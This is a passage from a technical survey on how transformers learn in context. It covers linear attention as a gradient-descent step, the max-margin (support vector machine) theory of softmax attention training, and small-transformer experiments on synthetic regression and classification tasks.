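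Training on varied inputs does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues drew new variances for each training prompt from an exponential distribution with mean one. Gradient flow still reaches the lowest loss, but with long prompts the trained layer's average answer is a third of the correct one. The layer has to use the same preconditioner for every prompt, and the loss depends most on prompts with large variances, where a long step causes the largest errors. The resulting compromise is a step size of 1/3, which is right only for a direction whose variance is 3. In the same paper's experiments, larger softmax transformers tolerated changes in variance better, though not at the largest scales.

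The table lists what each theorem assumes. In every row the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $I$ means equal variance in all directions. The results marked "not studied" concern the shape of the loss and hold wherever training starts, but they don't prove that training reaches the solutions they describe.

| Source | Data | Layers | Activation in attention | Initialisation | Result |
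|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | $\Sigma=I$, $w\sim N(0,I)$, noise | One | None (linear) | Not studied | Every lowest-loss setting takes one gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Any $\Sigma$, $w\sim N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$, noise | One | None | Not studied | The step has preconditioner $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
| Mahankali and colleagues | $\Sigma=I$, symmetric family of nonlinear functions, noise | One | None | Not studied | Still one step on linear regression |
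| Ahn and colleagues | Any $\Sigma$, $w\sim N(0,I)$, no noise | One | None | Not studied | A lowest-loss setting takes one preconditioned step |
| Ahn and colleagues | $\Sigma=I$, $w\sim N(0,I)$, no noise | Two, restricted symmetric weights | None | Not studied | Two steps, with a step size per coordinate |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any $\Sigma$, $w\sim N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$, no noise | Any number, restricted weights | None | Not studied | Near-stationary points with preconditioner $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
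| Ahn and colleagues | $\Sigma=I$, $w\sim N(0,I)$, no noise | One, with some weights fixed at zero | ReLU (negative scores become zero) | Not studied | Best weights have the same form as without ReLU |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any fixed $\Sigma$, $w\sim N(0,I)$, no noise, unlimited prompts | One | None | Small and balanced | Gradient flow reaches the lowest loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random diagonal $\Sigma$ for each prompt, otherwise the same | One | None | Small and balanced | Gradient flow reaches the lowest loss, but the layer predicts badly |

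### Newer theory with fewer assumptions

The 2023 convergence proof treats the product of the key and query matrices as one matrix, but real transformers train the two separately. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) compare the two cases in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. With a merged matrix, training has two fixed points (parameter values at which it would stop), and the loss drops abruptly, once. With separate matrices, there are exponentially many fixed points, and the loss falls in stages, with a long plateau near one fixed point before training moves on to the next. On the plateaus, the layer performs regression using only the directions in which the inputs vary most, and it adds directions as training continues. If training stops early, the network may therefore run a different algorithm from the one in the optimality theorems.

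Those stages also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the same kind of layer under an idealised form of Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. It finds that all the heads learn at the same time. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also keeps the matrices separate, and confines the hidden vectors to low-dimensional subspaces. Its analysis still requires a special initialisation, with the matrices starting as small multiples of the identity.

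Other papers drop the assumption of unlimited training prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) models training with a finite number of tasks, finite prompts and weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero), though it again merges the key and query matrices. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* finds that random fluctuations in a finite training set act as regularisation, an effect that cannot appear in an analysis with infinite data.

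*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, studies a linear transformer whose two layers share weights and whose inputs have two entries. The best preconditioner only stretches or shrinks the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more. The two-layer theorem of Ahn and colleagues, which gives each layer separate weights, has symmetric matrices that would rule out such a rotation.

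A small calculation shows how a rotation can help. Suppose the inputs in a prompt have variance 1.2 in one direction and 0.8 in the other. A step of size 1 overshoots in the first direction by 20 per cent and falls short in the second by 20 per cent. An identical second step leaves 4 per cent of the original error in each. Replacing the step size by the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.204\\0.204&1\end{pmatrix}$$

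passes some of each direction's error to the other, and after two identical steps the errors cancel almost exactly. Two layers with separate weights could instead use two different step sizes, 1/1.2 and 1/0.8, with the same result. Layers that share weights don't have that option.

*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that training converges for a linear transformer that applies one layer repeatedly. The task is to find the direction in which a set of points varies most. The power method does this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the data's covariance matrix and rescaling the result. Each pass through the trained layer performs one round of this, and the normalisation step does the rescaling. Training can therefore provably produce a standard iterative algorithm other than gradient descent on a regression loss.

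For classification, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training leads a single layer to perform one step of gradient descent with a normalised gradient. Some resemblance to gradient descent was expected, because the training targets came from a gradient descent "teacher". The difference from the teacher is more informative. The layer learned the normalised version, which is what its architecture can express.

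Recent papers also prove results about softmax attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends results about linear attention to softmax by comparing a softmax layer on long prompts with a linear layer on infinitely long ones. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) proves convergence for softmax directly, again with the key and query matrices merged into one.

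## Attention training as a support vector machine: the theorems

In this section, gradient descent is the procedure that trains the attention layer, whereas in the theorems about linear attention it was a computation that a trained layer might carry out on the examples in its prompt. The support vector machine restatement describes where gradient descent takes the key and query weights, and it depends on the softmax, which those theorems mostly leave out.

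### The classical result

Suppose each point $x_i$ in a dataset has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two groups. Usually many boundaries can. A hard-margin support vector machine chooses the one that stays farthest from the nearest points. It solves

$$\min_w \|w\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

and classifies a new point by the sign of $w\cdot x$. The distance from the boundary to the nearest points, called the margin, is $1/\|w\|$, so the shortest $w$ gives the widest margin. The points at exactly that distance are the support vectors. Moving any other point slightly doesn't change the solution.

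Logistic regression fits the same kind of boundary by minimising the sum of $\log(1+\exp(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i))$, which has no margin term. If $w$ separates the data, doubling $w$ makes every term smaller. The loss can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening $w$.

The direction of $w$ converges because the points nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss as $w$ grows. For example, one direction might put two points at distances 1 and 3 from the boundary, while another puts both at distance 2. When $w$ has length 1, the losses are 0.36 and 0.25. When it has length 10, the first loss is about 11,000 times the second. For long $w$, the loss depends almost entirely on the smallest distance, which the support vector machine maximises. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data converges to the support vector machine's direction,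 a standard example of implicit bias.

### From points to tokens

Tarzanagh and colleagues transfer this argument to one softmax attention layer. Each of their $n$ training inputs has $T$ tokens $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iT}$, a query token $z_i$ and a label $Y_i$ of +1 or −1. The layer averages the tokens, and a fixed vector $r$, the prediction head, turns the average into a number:

$$f_i=r\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{it}\,x_{it}$$

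The attention weights $a_{it}$ are the softmax of the attention scores $x_{it}^\top W z_i$. The matrix $W=W_K^\top W_Q$ combines the key and query weights, which are the only weights that change in training. Tarzanagh and colleagues keep the prediction head fixed because a flexible one could fit the labels regardless of the attention weights.

They give each token a score, $\gamma_{it}=Y_i\,(r\cdot x_{it})$, which measures how strongly the token alone would push the prediction towards the correct label. We call it the "label score" to distinguish it from the attention score $x_{it}^\top Wz_i$. The attention weights add up to one, so $Y_if_i$ is a weighted average of the label scores and can't exceed the highest one. Since the loss falls as $Y_if_i$ rises, it is lowest when all the attention goes to the token with the highest label score, the "optimal" token. If every token in an input favours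 the wrong label, the optimal token is the least wrong one, and the loss levels off above zero.

With finite weights, softmax gives every token some attention, so the layer never quite reaches the lowest loss. If some $W$ ranks the optimal token first in every input, multiplying that $W$ by a larger and larger number brings the loss as close to the minimum as we like. The weights therefore have a reason to grow without limit, as in logistic regression. Once they are large, the attention on an unwanted token is roughly the exponential of minus the gap between its attention score and the optimal token's. The smallest gap accounts for most of the remaining loss, so among matrices of a given size the best one makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Its direction is the solution of

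$$\min_W \|W\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_{i,\text{opt}}-x_{it})^\top W z_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every input } i \text{ and every } t\neq\text{opt}$$

This is a support vector machine whose data points are differences between tokens, paired with queries. The constraint requires the optimal token's attention score to exceed every other token's by at least one.

The result doesn't need the logistic loss, because the exponential comes from the softmax rather than the loss. It holds even for the linear loss $-Y_if_i$.

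Tarzanagh and colleagues' most general proof of convergence to this direction is for the regularisation path, which is the sequence of lowest-loss $W$ as a limit on the size of $W$ rises towards infinity. The theorem requires a unique optimal token in each input and a $W$ that satisfies all the constraints. Such a $W$ exists for almost every dataset if the token vectors have at least $\max(n, T-1)$ entries. With the 512-entry vectors of the 2017 transformer, this guarantee would cover at most 512 training inputs. Language models are trained on far more, although a suitable $W$ can exist even when this condition fails.

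### A worked example

Suppose there is a single input with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first token is optimal, and the query $z$ has length one. The attention scores are the dot products of the tokens with the mapped query $Wz$, so the constraint requires the first entry of $Wz$ to exceed the second by at least one. The shortest $Wz$ that satisfies this is (0.5, −0.5).

This solution gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which puts only 73.1 per cent of the attention on the first token. Multiplying the solution by 5 raises the gap between the scores to 5 and the first token's share to about 99.3 per cent. Multiplying it by 10 raises the share to 99.995 per cent.

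A mapped query along (1, 0) would also favour the first token. At the same length as (2.5, −2.5), though, it produces a gap of only 3.54 and gives the first token 97.2 per cent of the attention, which leaves about four times as much on the wrong token as (2.5, −2.5) does.

### One combined matrix or two separate ones

The solution depends on the constraints and on how we measure the size of $W$. If training adjusts $W$ directly, the relevant measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Transformers train $W_K$ and $W_Q$ separately, so it is natural to limit the size of these two factors instead. Among all pairs of factors with product $W$, the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12(\|W_K\|^2+\|W_Q\|^2)$ is the nuclear norm of $W$, the sum of its singular values. These are the amounts by which $W$ stretches space along its main directions. The Frobenius norm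 is the square root of the sum of their squares. Minimising the plain sum instead tends to make some singular values exactly zero, which lowers the rank of $W$.

Two inputs are enough to separate the two solutions. Suppose the queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each input has one unwanted token. In the first input, the optimal token minus the unwanted one is (1, 0). In the second it is (0.6, 0.8). The solutions under the two norms are

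$$W_{\text{Frobenius}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{nuclear}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices create a gap of exactly one in each input. The left matrix has the smaller Frobenius norm (1.41 against 1.58), and the right one has the smaller nuclear norm (1.58 against 1.90). The right matrix, which results from separate training, has rank one and maps both queries to the same vector, (1, 0.5), which works for both inputs. The left matrix, which results from direct training, maps each query to a different direction.

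Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the nuclear-norm result only for the regularisation path. For gradient descent on separate matrices, they find in experiments that the product aligns with the nuclear-norm solution. Sheen and colleagues proved in 2024, according to a later paper by Julistiono, that gradient flow on the separate matrices minimises the nuclear norm.

Under either norm, the rank of the solution is at most $n$, the number of training inputs. For a language model this bound adds no constraint, because the number of training sequences far exceeds the number of entries in a token vector. Low rank in a large model would have to come from the nuclear norm or from regularities in the data, and we can only tell whether it occurs by measuring it.

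### When training settles for a local solution

The regularisation path always finds the lowest loss for a given size, but gradient descent follows the slope from its starting point and can miss it. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) had already found this problem in a simpler model, which trains one query vector $p$ shared by all inputs. With a fixed query token, gradient descent on $W$ is equivalent to gradient descent on $p$ with a rescaled step size.

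Consider three tokens whose keys are the numbers −1, 0 and 1 and whose label scores are 0.8, 0 and 1, with a query $p$ that is also a single number. At $p=0$, each token gets a third of the attention, and the average label score is 0.6. Training from there increases $p$ without limit and moves attention to the third token, which is optimal. If training starts at $p=-1$ instead, the average is 0.62. A small step towards zero would lower it, because much of the attention leaving the first token would go to the middle one, which scores 0. Training therefore pushes $p$ towards minus infinity, and the head selects the first token, whose label score is 0.8.

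Tarzanagh and colleagues call a choice of tokens locally optimal if each chosen token has a higher label score than its neighbours, the tokens whose constraints hold with equality in the support vector machine that selects it. In the example, the middle token is the first token's only neighbour. They prove that gradient descent on $W$ converges to the corresponding max-margin direction if it starts close enough to that direction and with large enough weights. In their discussion they call the bias independent of the initialisation, but under this theorem the starting point can determine which tokens are selected.

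The paper on a single query vector proves convergence to the global solution only for one training input whose non-optimal tokens all have equal label scores. With the combined matrix $W$, Tarzanagh and colleagues extend the proof to many inputs by assuming instead that the first gradient step already ranks every optimal token first and that no later step undoes this ranking. They conjecture that high-dimensional token vectors make the local solutions disappear. In their experiments with random data, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100 per cent as the dimension grew. When the global solution had a small margin, training tended to reach a local one with a larger margin.

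### A limit of training, not a description of the forward pass

The head computes a softmax average throughout training. Its forward pass doesn't solve a support vector machine, and the support vectors come from the training set, not from the prompt. The max-margin theorems describe the kernel smoother that training approaches, one whose temperature falls towards zero until it copies a single value. They don't guarantee that the head selects a useful token in a new input.

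The proven rate of convergence is also slow. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) proves a bound on how far the direction of the weights is from the max-margin solution after $k$ steps of ordinary gradient descent. The bound is proportional to $(\log\log k)^2/\log k$. Ignoring the constant, this falls from about 0.50 after a million steps to 0.40 after a trillion. Convergence may be faster in practice. The paper cites a rate of $k^{-3/4}$ that Vasudeva and colleagues proved for nearly orthogonal tokens. But when training stops, the direction can still be far from the limit even if the model gives most of its attention to the right tokens.

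The main theorem of Julistiono and colleagues replaces gradient descent with mirror descent, a family of methods that measure the size of a step differently. With a measure based on the sum of the $p$-th powers of the entries, the weights converge to the solution of a support vector machine that minimises the corresponding $p$-norm instead of the Frobenius norm. Gradient descent is the case $p=2$. The theorem still assumes that the prediction head is fixed and that training starts near a locally optimal direction. The limit therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on attention, and these theorems don't cover Adam, which trains most transformers. In their experiments on classifying movie reviews, a three-layer model reached 83.5 per cent accuracy with $p=1.1$, against 81.7 per cent with gradient descent.

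### Selecting several tokens

Everything so far relies on a linear prediction head, for which a single token is always best. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that a nonlinear one can change this. If the head subtracts a multiple of the squared length of its input, for instance, averaging two perpendicular tokens of length one halves the penalty, and the best attention pattern may spread over several tokens. They propose that the trained weights then have two parts,

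$$W\approx W_{\text{finite}}+R\,W_{\text{direction}},\qquad R\to\infty$$

The growing part drives the attention on unselected tokens to zero and treats the selected ones alike. The finite part sets the proportions among the selected tokens. In small experiments with a ReLU head, the formula's average correlation with the trained weights exceeded 0.99 at the higher dimensions. But the experiments took the selected tokens and their proportions from the finished run, and discarded runs in which it was unclear whether a token counted as selected. The formula doesn't predict which tokens will be selected, so it can describe the weights only once the selection is known.

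*Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a decomposition of this kind for a single layer that predicts the next token, with the input's last token as the query. Here the training data determine the selection. The paper defines a graph for each possible last token. Each training input ending in that token adds arrows from the observed next token to every other token in the input. Suppose one input contains A and B and continues with A, while another with the same last token contains B and C and continues with B. The arrows then rank A above B and B above C. If a third input with that last token contains A and B but continues with B, arrows run both ways between A and B, and the two are tied.

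The corresponding support vector machine requires a gap of at least one between ranked tokens and no gap between tied ones. As the weights grow, the attention on every token ranked below the best ones available approaches zero. The finite part of the weights divides the attention among tied tokens to fit the data. If inputs with A and B continue with A twice as often as with B, A gets two thirds of the attention and B gets one third.

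In this result, gradient descent also reaches the global solution from any starting point, because the training problem is convex with the loss $-\log(\text{output for the correct token})$. For this result, Li and colleagues assume that the next token always appears in the input. They also fix a prediction head that responds to each token's own vector with 1 and to every other token's with 0. This is possible only if the vocabulary is no larger than the number of entries in a token vector. The 2017 translation model's vocabulary was about 70 times larger than this limit. With a squared loss or a more general head, gradient descent ended in local solutions in their experiments.

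### Copying what followed an earlier match

The squared loss is harder to analyse because it penalises overshooting, so larger weights are not always better. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) study it in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, using a task where the model must find an earlier token that matches the last one and copy the token that followed it. For example, if a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr", the model should copy "Okafor". The tokens are random Gaussian vectors, so there are no fixed associations to memorise.

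For the theory, they use exact matches, freeze an earlier layer that links each token to its predecessor, and fix the value matrix at its correct setting, so only $W$ changes. They prove that with high probability no finite $W$ gives zero error on such data, because the output is an average of tokens and copying one of them exactly requires giving it all the attention. So $W$ must grow in any run whose loss goes to zero.

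The direction of these weights approaches the max-margin solution under further conditions. Gonon and colleagues assume that the loss reaches zero in the limit, that the squared gradients have a finite sum, and that certain interactions between tokens, which a logistic loss would not produce, stabilize or fade. They checked these conditions on one representative run. In other settings, the cosine similarity between the trained weights and the predicted direction had reached only 0.8 to 0.95 when training stopped, and they can't tell whether those runs were converging slowly or heading in a different direction.

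When the theorem applies, the gap between the matching token's attention score and the next-highest score eventually grows like half the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a gap of 5 would take about 22,000 steps and a gap of 10 about 485 million.

### Training the rest of the layer

Most of these results differ from ordinary training in that they assume a fixed prediction head. The paper on a single query vector partly addresses this by following the regularisation path with both the head and the query vector free. It shows that, under suitable geometric conditions, each converges to its own max-margin solution. The head becomes an ordinary support vector machine that separates the selected tokens by label.

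Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, train both with gradient descent on data in which a small fraction of the labels are flipped. Each input has one signal token, which indicates the true label, among random noise tokens. After two steps with a carefully chosen step size, the model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs almost as well as possible. It does this by giving most of the attention to noise tokens in the mislabelled inputs while keeping enough on the signal token in the others. Magen and colleagues also show that max-margin solutions can fit the training labels perfectly and still generalise well in the same way if the signal is strong enough. Attention can therefore select a token only because it helps the model memorise a wrong label. The two-step theorem requires very long token vectors,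 with more than a million entries for a thousand training inputs.

All of this work also fixes the token vectors, although a transformer learns them. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, train the token vectors for one gradient step and then train only the query vector. The first step moves each token's vector along the prediction head, in proportion to how much more often the token appears with positive labels than with negative ones. The query then grows without limit. If its direction converges, the limit is a max-margin solution that selects every token that determines a label, and possibly some irrelevant ones. Unlike the local theorems, this result does not require training to start near the solution.

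Wu and colleagues still assume that the prediction head is fixed, that exactly one token in each input determines the label, and that all other tokens are balanced between the labels. For ten inputs of ten tokens, their condition on the dimension requires more than $10^{89}$ entries per vector. Their experiments suggest that attention also selects informative tokens when these conditions don't hold. They trained all the parameters of one- and two-layer models on IMDB and Yelp reviews, and the tokens most specific to one kind of review received the highest attention scores. However, the plots don't compare the trained query with a max-margin solution.

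Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study whether attention becomes selective even when the task doesn't require it. Low entropy here means that a few tokens receive most of the attention. Their model has no input tokens or queries, just a trainable attention score and a trainable value for each position. Uniform attention would work, since every position could learn the same value, but under the logistic loss gradient flow drives all the attention to one position. A position whose initial value is slightly more useful gains attention, which increases the gradient on its value and makes it more useful still. If all the scores start equal, the position that leads at the start keeps its lead.

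This result does not require fixed values, but it is not a max-margin theorem, and it covers only a single fixed target. The outcome also depends on the loss. In regression, the error shrinks so quickly that the scores change by only a finite amount in total, and attention becomes only partly concentrated. Varre and colleagues did not observe the effect when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which does not force the attention weights to sum to a fixed total. They suggest that the effect helps explain attention sinks. It can also make a model fragile. They trained softmax classifiers on inputs in which any single token reveals the label, and with one layer and one head, changing one token often reversed the prediction. Adding heads and layers gradually removed this weakness, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

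## What small transformers learn on synthetic tasks

The theorems about training mostly cover one or two simplified layers. To see what ordinary training produces, researchers train small transformers from scratch on tasks with a known best answer and compare the results with familiar algorithms. Garg and colleagues established this approach in 2022 with in-context linear regression. They trained a standard transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts per step.

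### Matching least squares

Any method that finds the hidden vector $w$ could explain the network's accuracy with 20 or 40 examples. Shorter prompts help distinguish between methods because, with fewer examples than entries in $w$, many vectors fit the data. Least squares by convention picks the shortest. Garg and colleagues measured the direction in which moving the query changes the network's prediction fastest, which for a linear model is the direction of its weight vector. On these shorter prompts, that direction aligned almost perfectly with the shortest fitting vector.

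Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared right answers that a network has learned a particular algorithm. When the outputs are noisy and there are about as many examples as unknowns, least squares fits the noise and its error rises sharply, then falls as more examples are added. Ridge regression with the right penalty works better here. The network, trained without noise, showed the same rise and fall as least squares.

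The network doesn't always match least squares, though. Given 40 noiseless examples, least squares makes no error, however large the inputs are. The network's error on such prompts rose from 0.0006 to 0.043 when Garg and colleagues doubled the inputs, and to 0.58 when they tripled them. Tripling $w$ instead raised the error only to 0.028. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the network did about as well as least squares for 10 examples and then stopped improving.

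Akyürek and colleagues compared a 16-layer transformer, with 4 heads per layer and vectors of 512 entries, with a wider range of methods on inputs with eight entries. These methods can give different predictions for the same prompt. For example, if the prompt's only example has input (1, 0) and output 2, and the query is (3, 0), least squares gives 6, ridge regression with penalty 1 gives 3, copying the nearest example gives 2, and one gradient step of size 0.1 gives 0.6. The researchers measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and each method's. They also fitted a linear function to the network's predictions on extra inputs and compared its weights with those of each method. By both measures, the network was close to least squares and clearly further from the other methods.

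The best match changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the data. Wide, deep networks approached the Bayesian prediction, which has the lowest average error given how the experimenter generates the tasks. For Gaussian tasks with noisy outputs, this prediction comes from ridge regression with a penalty matched to the noise.

Training minimizes squared error, so a large enough transformer that trains successfully should end up near the lowest-error prediction. It could get there in many ways, since matrix inversion, recursive least squares and gradient descent run to convergence all give the same weights when there are enough noiseless examples. If a transformer's predictions match least squares, we therefore learn what it computes on prompts like those in its training data, but very little about how it computes it.

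For this reason, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, which are small models that predict a given quantity from a network's internal vectors. The probes recovered the weight vector and related sums of products from the late layers. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and a probe can also recover information that the network never uses.

### Counting steps layer by layer

Two algorithms can reach the same answer through different steps, so the intermediate results matter. The simplest case has only one step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts of ten examples, where each input had ten entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Across five training runs, the layer's loss was identical to that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and the sensitivities of the two models to the query pointed in almost exactly the same direction.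 The two still agreed when the inputs were larger or smaller than in training. This result and the blended weights described earlier are the closest matches found so far between a trained attention layer and a hand-built algorithm.

Stacked linear attention layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps because each layer also transformed the inputs to even out their variation, a method called GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

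In 2023 Deqing Fu and colleagues took predictions from successive layers of a trained softmax transformer and asked which algorithm improves at the same rate. Their candidate was a form of Newton's method, which estimates the inverse that least squares needs. With $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ and a rough first guess $B_0$, it repeats

$$B_{k+1}=2B_k-B_kSB_k,\qquad w_k=B_k\sum_i y_ix_i$$

Each update squares the remaining error $I-SB_k$, so that $I-SB_{k+1}=(I-SB_k)^2$. Gradient descent only multiplies its error by a fixed factor at each step. The prompt used earlier has pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), query 3 and correct answer 6. Here $S=5$, and both methods can start from a prediction of 3.

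| Further steps | Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | Newton's method, $B_0=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent takes eight steps in total to reach 5.977. Newton's method is called second-order because it uses both the slope of the loss and its curvature, which $S$ describes.

Fu and colleagues found that the transformer's error fell from layer to layer at the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer reducing it about as much as three Newton updates. Gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match this, so the result is hard to reconcile with each layer performing one plain gradient step. The result doesn't establish that the layers run Newton's updates, since any method that squares its error at each step would look similar, and GD++ also corrects for curvature.

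### Recalling trained tasks or solving new ones

All these networks were trained on prompts that nearly always used a new $w$. A network trained on only a few tasks could memorise them and use the prompt only to identify the current one. Suppose every training prompt comes from $y=x$ or $y=3x$. Given examples of $y=5x$ and the query 10, a network that selects the nearest memorised task outputs 30, while one that performs regression outputs 50.

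Garg and colleagues limited the number of distinct vectors $w$ in training. With 1,000 of them, the network could learn new functions to some extent. With 10,000, it did almost as well as with no limit, though that was far too few for recall to explain its accuracy. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues used noisy linear regression to study the shift from recalling training tasks to solving new ones. Below a threshold number of training tasks, their transformer behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior includes only those tasks. Above it, the transformer came close to ridge regression and could solve tasks that were not in its training data.

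Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced a similar changeover to particular parts of a network. They drew $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and they trained a two-layer transformer with 64-entry vectors to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. The network can generalise, by predicting from statistics of the sequence so far, or memorise, by identifying which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence. In either case it can use how often each state occurs or which state follows which, giving four possible strategies. The network's predictions came close to those of each strategy at different values of $K$ and stages of training.

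To find the mechanism behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. When the network generalises from pairs of states, a first-layer head attends to the previous state. A second-layer head then finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. Researchers call this pair an induction head. When the network memorises from pairs, the first layer again links each state to its predecessor, but the second-layer head spreads its attention widely. The network builds a summary of the whole chain, which its later layers use to retrieve stored transition probabilities.

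The kernel-smoother restatement helps explain the first mechanism. The second-layer head averages outcomes over matching cases, with a kernel near zero for all others. The formula also holds in the memorising network, but it explains far less there because the weights are spread out and much of the computation happens in the MLPs.

Below one threshold in $K$, the memorising circuit forms before the induction head can. Above it, the induction head forms first, after a training time that doesn't depend on $K$. The network may still memorise later, so the algorithm one finds can depend on when training stopped. The time before memorisation grows roughly as $1/(K_2-K)^2$, where $K_2$ is a second threshold, so halving the distance to $K_2$ quadruples the wait. Gibson and colleagues propose that above $K_2$ the network lacks the capacity to store the chains and generalises indefinitely.

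They also built a minimal model of the memorising circuit and found that, with a suitable architecture, it too could generalise optimally to new chains. So two different mechanisms can produce the same optimal predictions.

### Softmax attention as a gradient step in kernel space

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, asked whether gradient descent still describes a trained layer when it has softmax and the task is classification. Each prompt contains 100 labelled points on a sphere, 20 from each of five classes. Each class has a hidden vector, new for every prompt, and a point belongs to the class whose vector is nearest. The network is a single attention head with no MLP.

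Start with a linear classifier that gives every class the same score. One gradient step on its cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the probability it gives the correct class) adds the same amount to every class, which doesn't affect the prediction, plus a class-specific part. For class $c$ at the query $x$, that part is

$$s_c=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,c}x_i\cdot x$$

where the sum runs over the examples of that class. Linear attention can compute this. Taking the same step in the feature space of a kernel $K$ replaces the dot product with $K(x_i,x)$, which lets the classifier draw curved boundaries. Softmax attention on vectors of length one uses a Gaussian kernel and also divides by the total:

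$$s_c=g\,\frac{\sum_{i\in c}K(x_i,x)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}K(x_l,x)}$$

Here $g$ is a trained constant. Comparing the two formulas gives a step size of $\eta=g\,n/\sum_l K(x_l,x)$, which is smaller when many examples lie near the query. Dragutinović and colleagues call this step size a context-adaptive learning rate.

For example, a prompt might have one example of class A with kernel value 0.6 and one of class B with kernel value 0.4. If $\eta/n=10$, the scores are 6 and 4, and A gets a probability of 88 per cent. If both examples are further away, with kernel values 0.06 and 0.04, the scores fall to 0.6 and 0.4, and A's probability falls to 55 per cent. Softmax attention with $g=10$ gives A 88 per cent in both cases.

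The second formula is also $g$ times the Nadaraya–Watson estimate of how common class $c$ is near the query. The "adaptive learning rate" is the smoother's denominator. So if a trained head follows this formula, measuring its outputs or weights cannot show whether kernel gradient descent or kernel smoothing describes it better.

Trained heads mostly follow the formula. Dragutinović and colleagues searched for the best $g$ and kernel width, then compared the formula with the trained head on 512 prompts. For points with five entries, the loss, the probability of the correct class and the spread of the predicted probabilities agreed almost exactly on each prompt. The trained matrices also resembled the hand-built ones. With ten entries the two differed slightly, which the researchers attributed to unfinished training.

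They then removed one feature at a time. A softmax head with its kernel width fixed at 1 gained little from the adaptive step size. A kernel step with the best width but a constant step size was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but its loss was higher because it used the same step size in crowded and sparse regions. Most of softmax's accuracy advantage over linear attention therefore came from learning the kernel width.

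Not every run found this solution, even with the same architecture and task. Most heads attended to the examples most similar to the query and copied their labels, but some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The solution also did not always last. When Dragutinović and colleagues added an MLP and reused the same 16 sets of class vectors throughout training, the network first learned to classify from the prompt, then gradually lost the ability as it memorised the sets. The attention weights resembled the kernel construction when this ability peaked, but no longer did by the end of training.

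### Nonlinear regression

Garg and colleagues also trained separate transformers on three kinds of function that least squares handles badly, each with 20-entry inputs. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.

| Function | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 3 nonzero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favours zero weights) |
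| Two-layer neural network, 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (same kind of network, trained on the examples) |
| Decision tree of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, which combines many trees) |

XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, since these trees depend on nothing else. The transformer still did much better, and Garg and colleagues could not say what algorithm it used. The transformer trained on neural networks could also learn linear functions, but more slowly than least squares. After 20 examples its error was 0.34, close to the 0.37 of a neural network fitted to the same examples.

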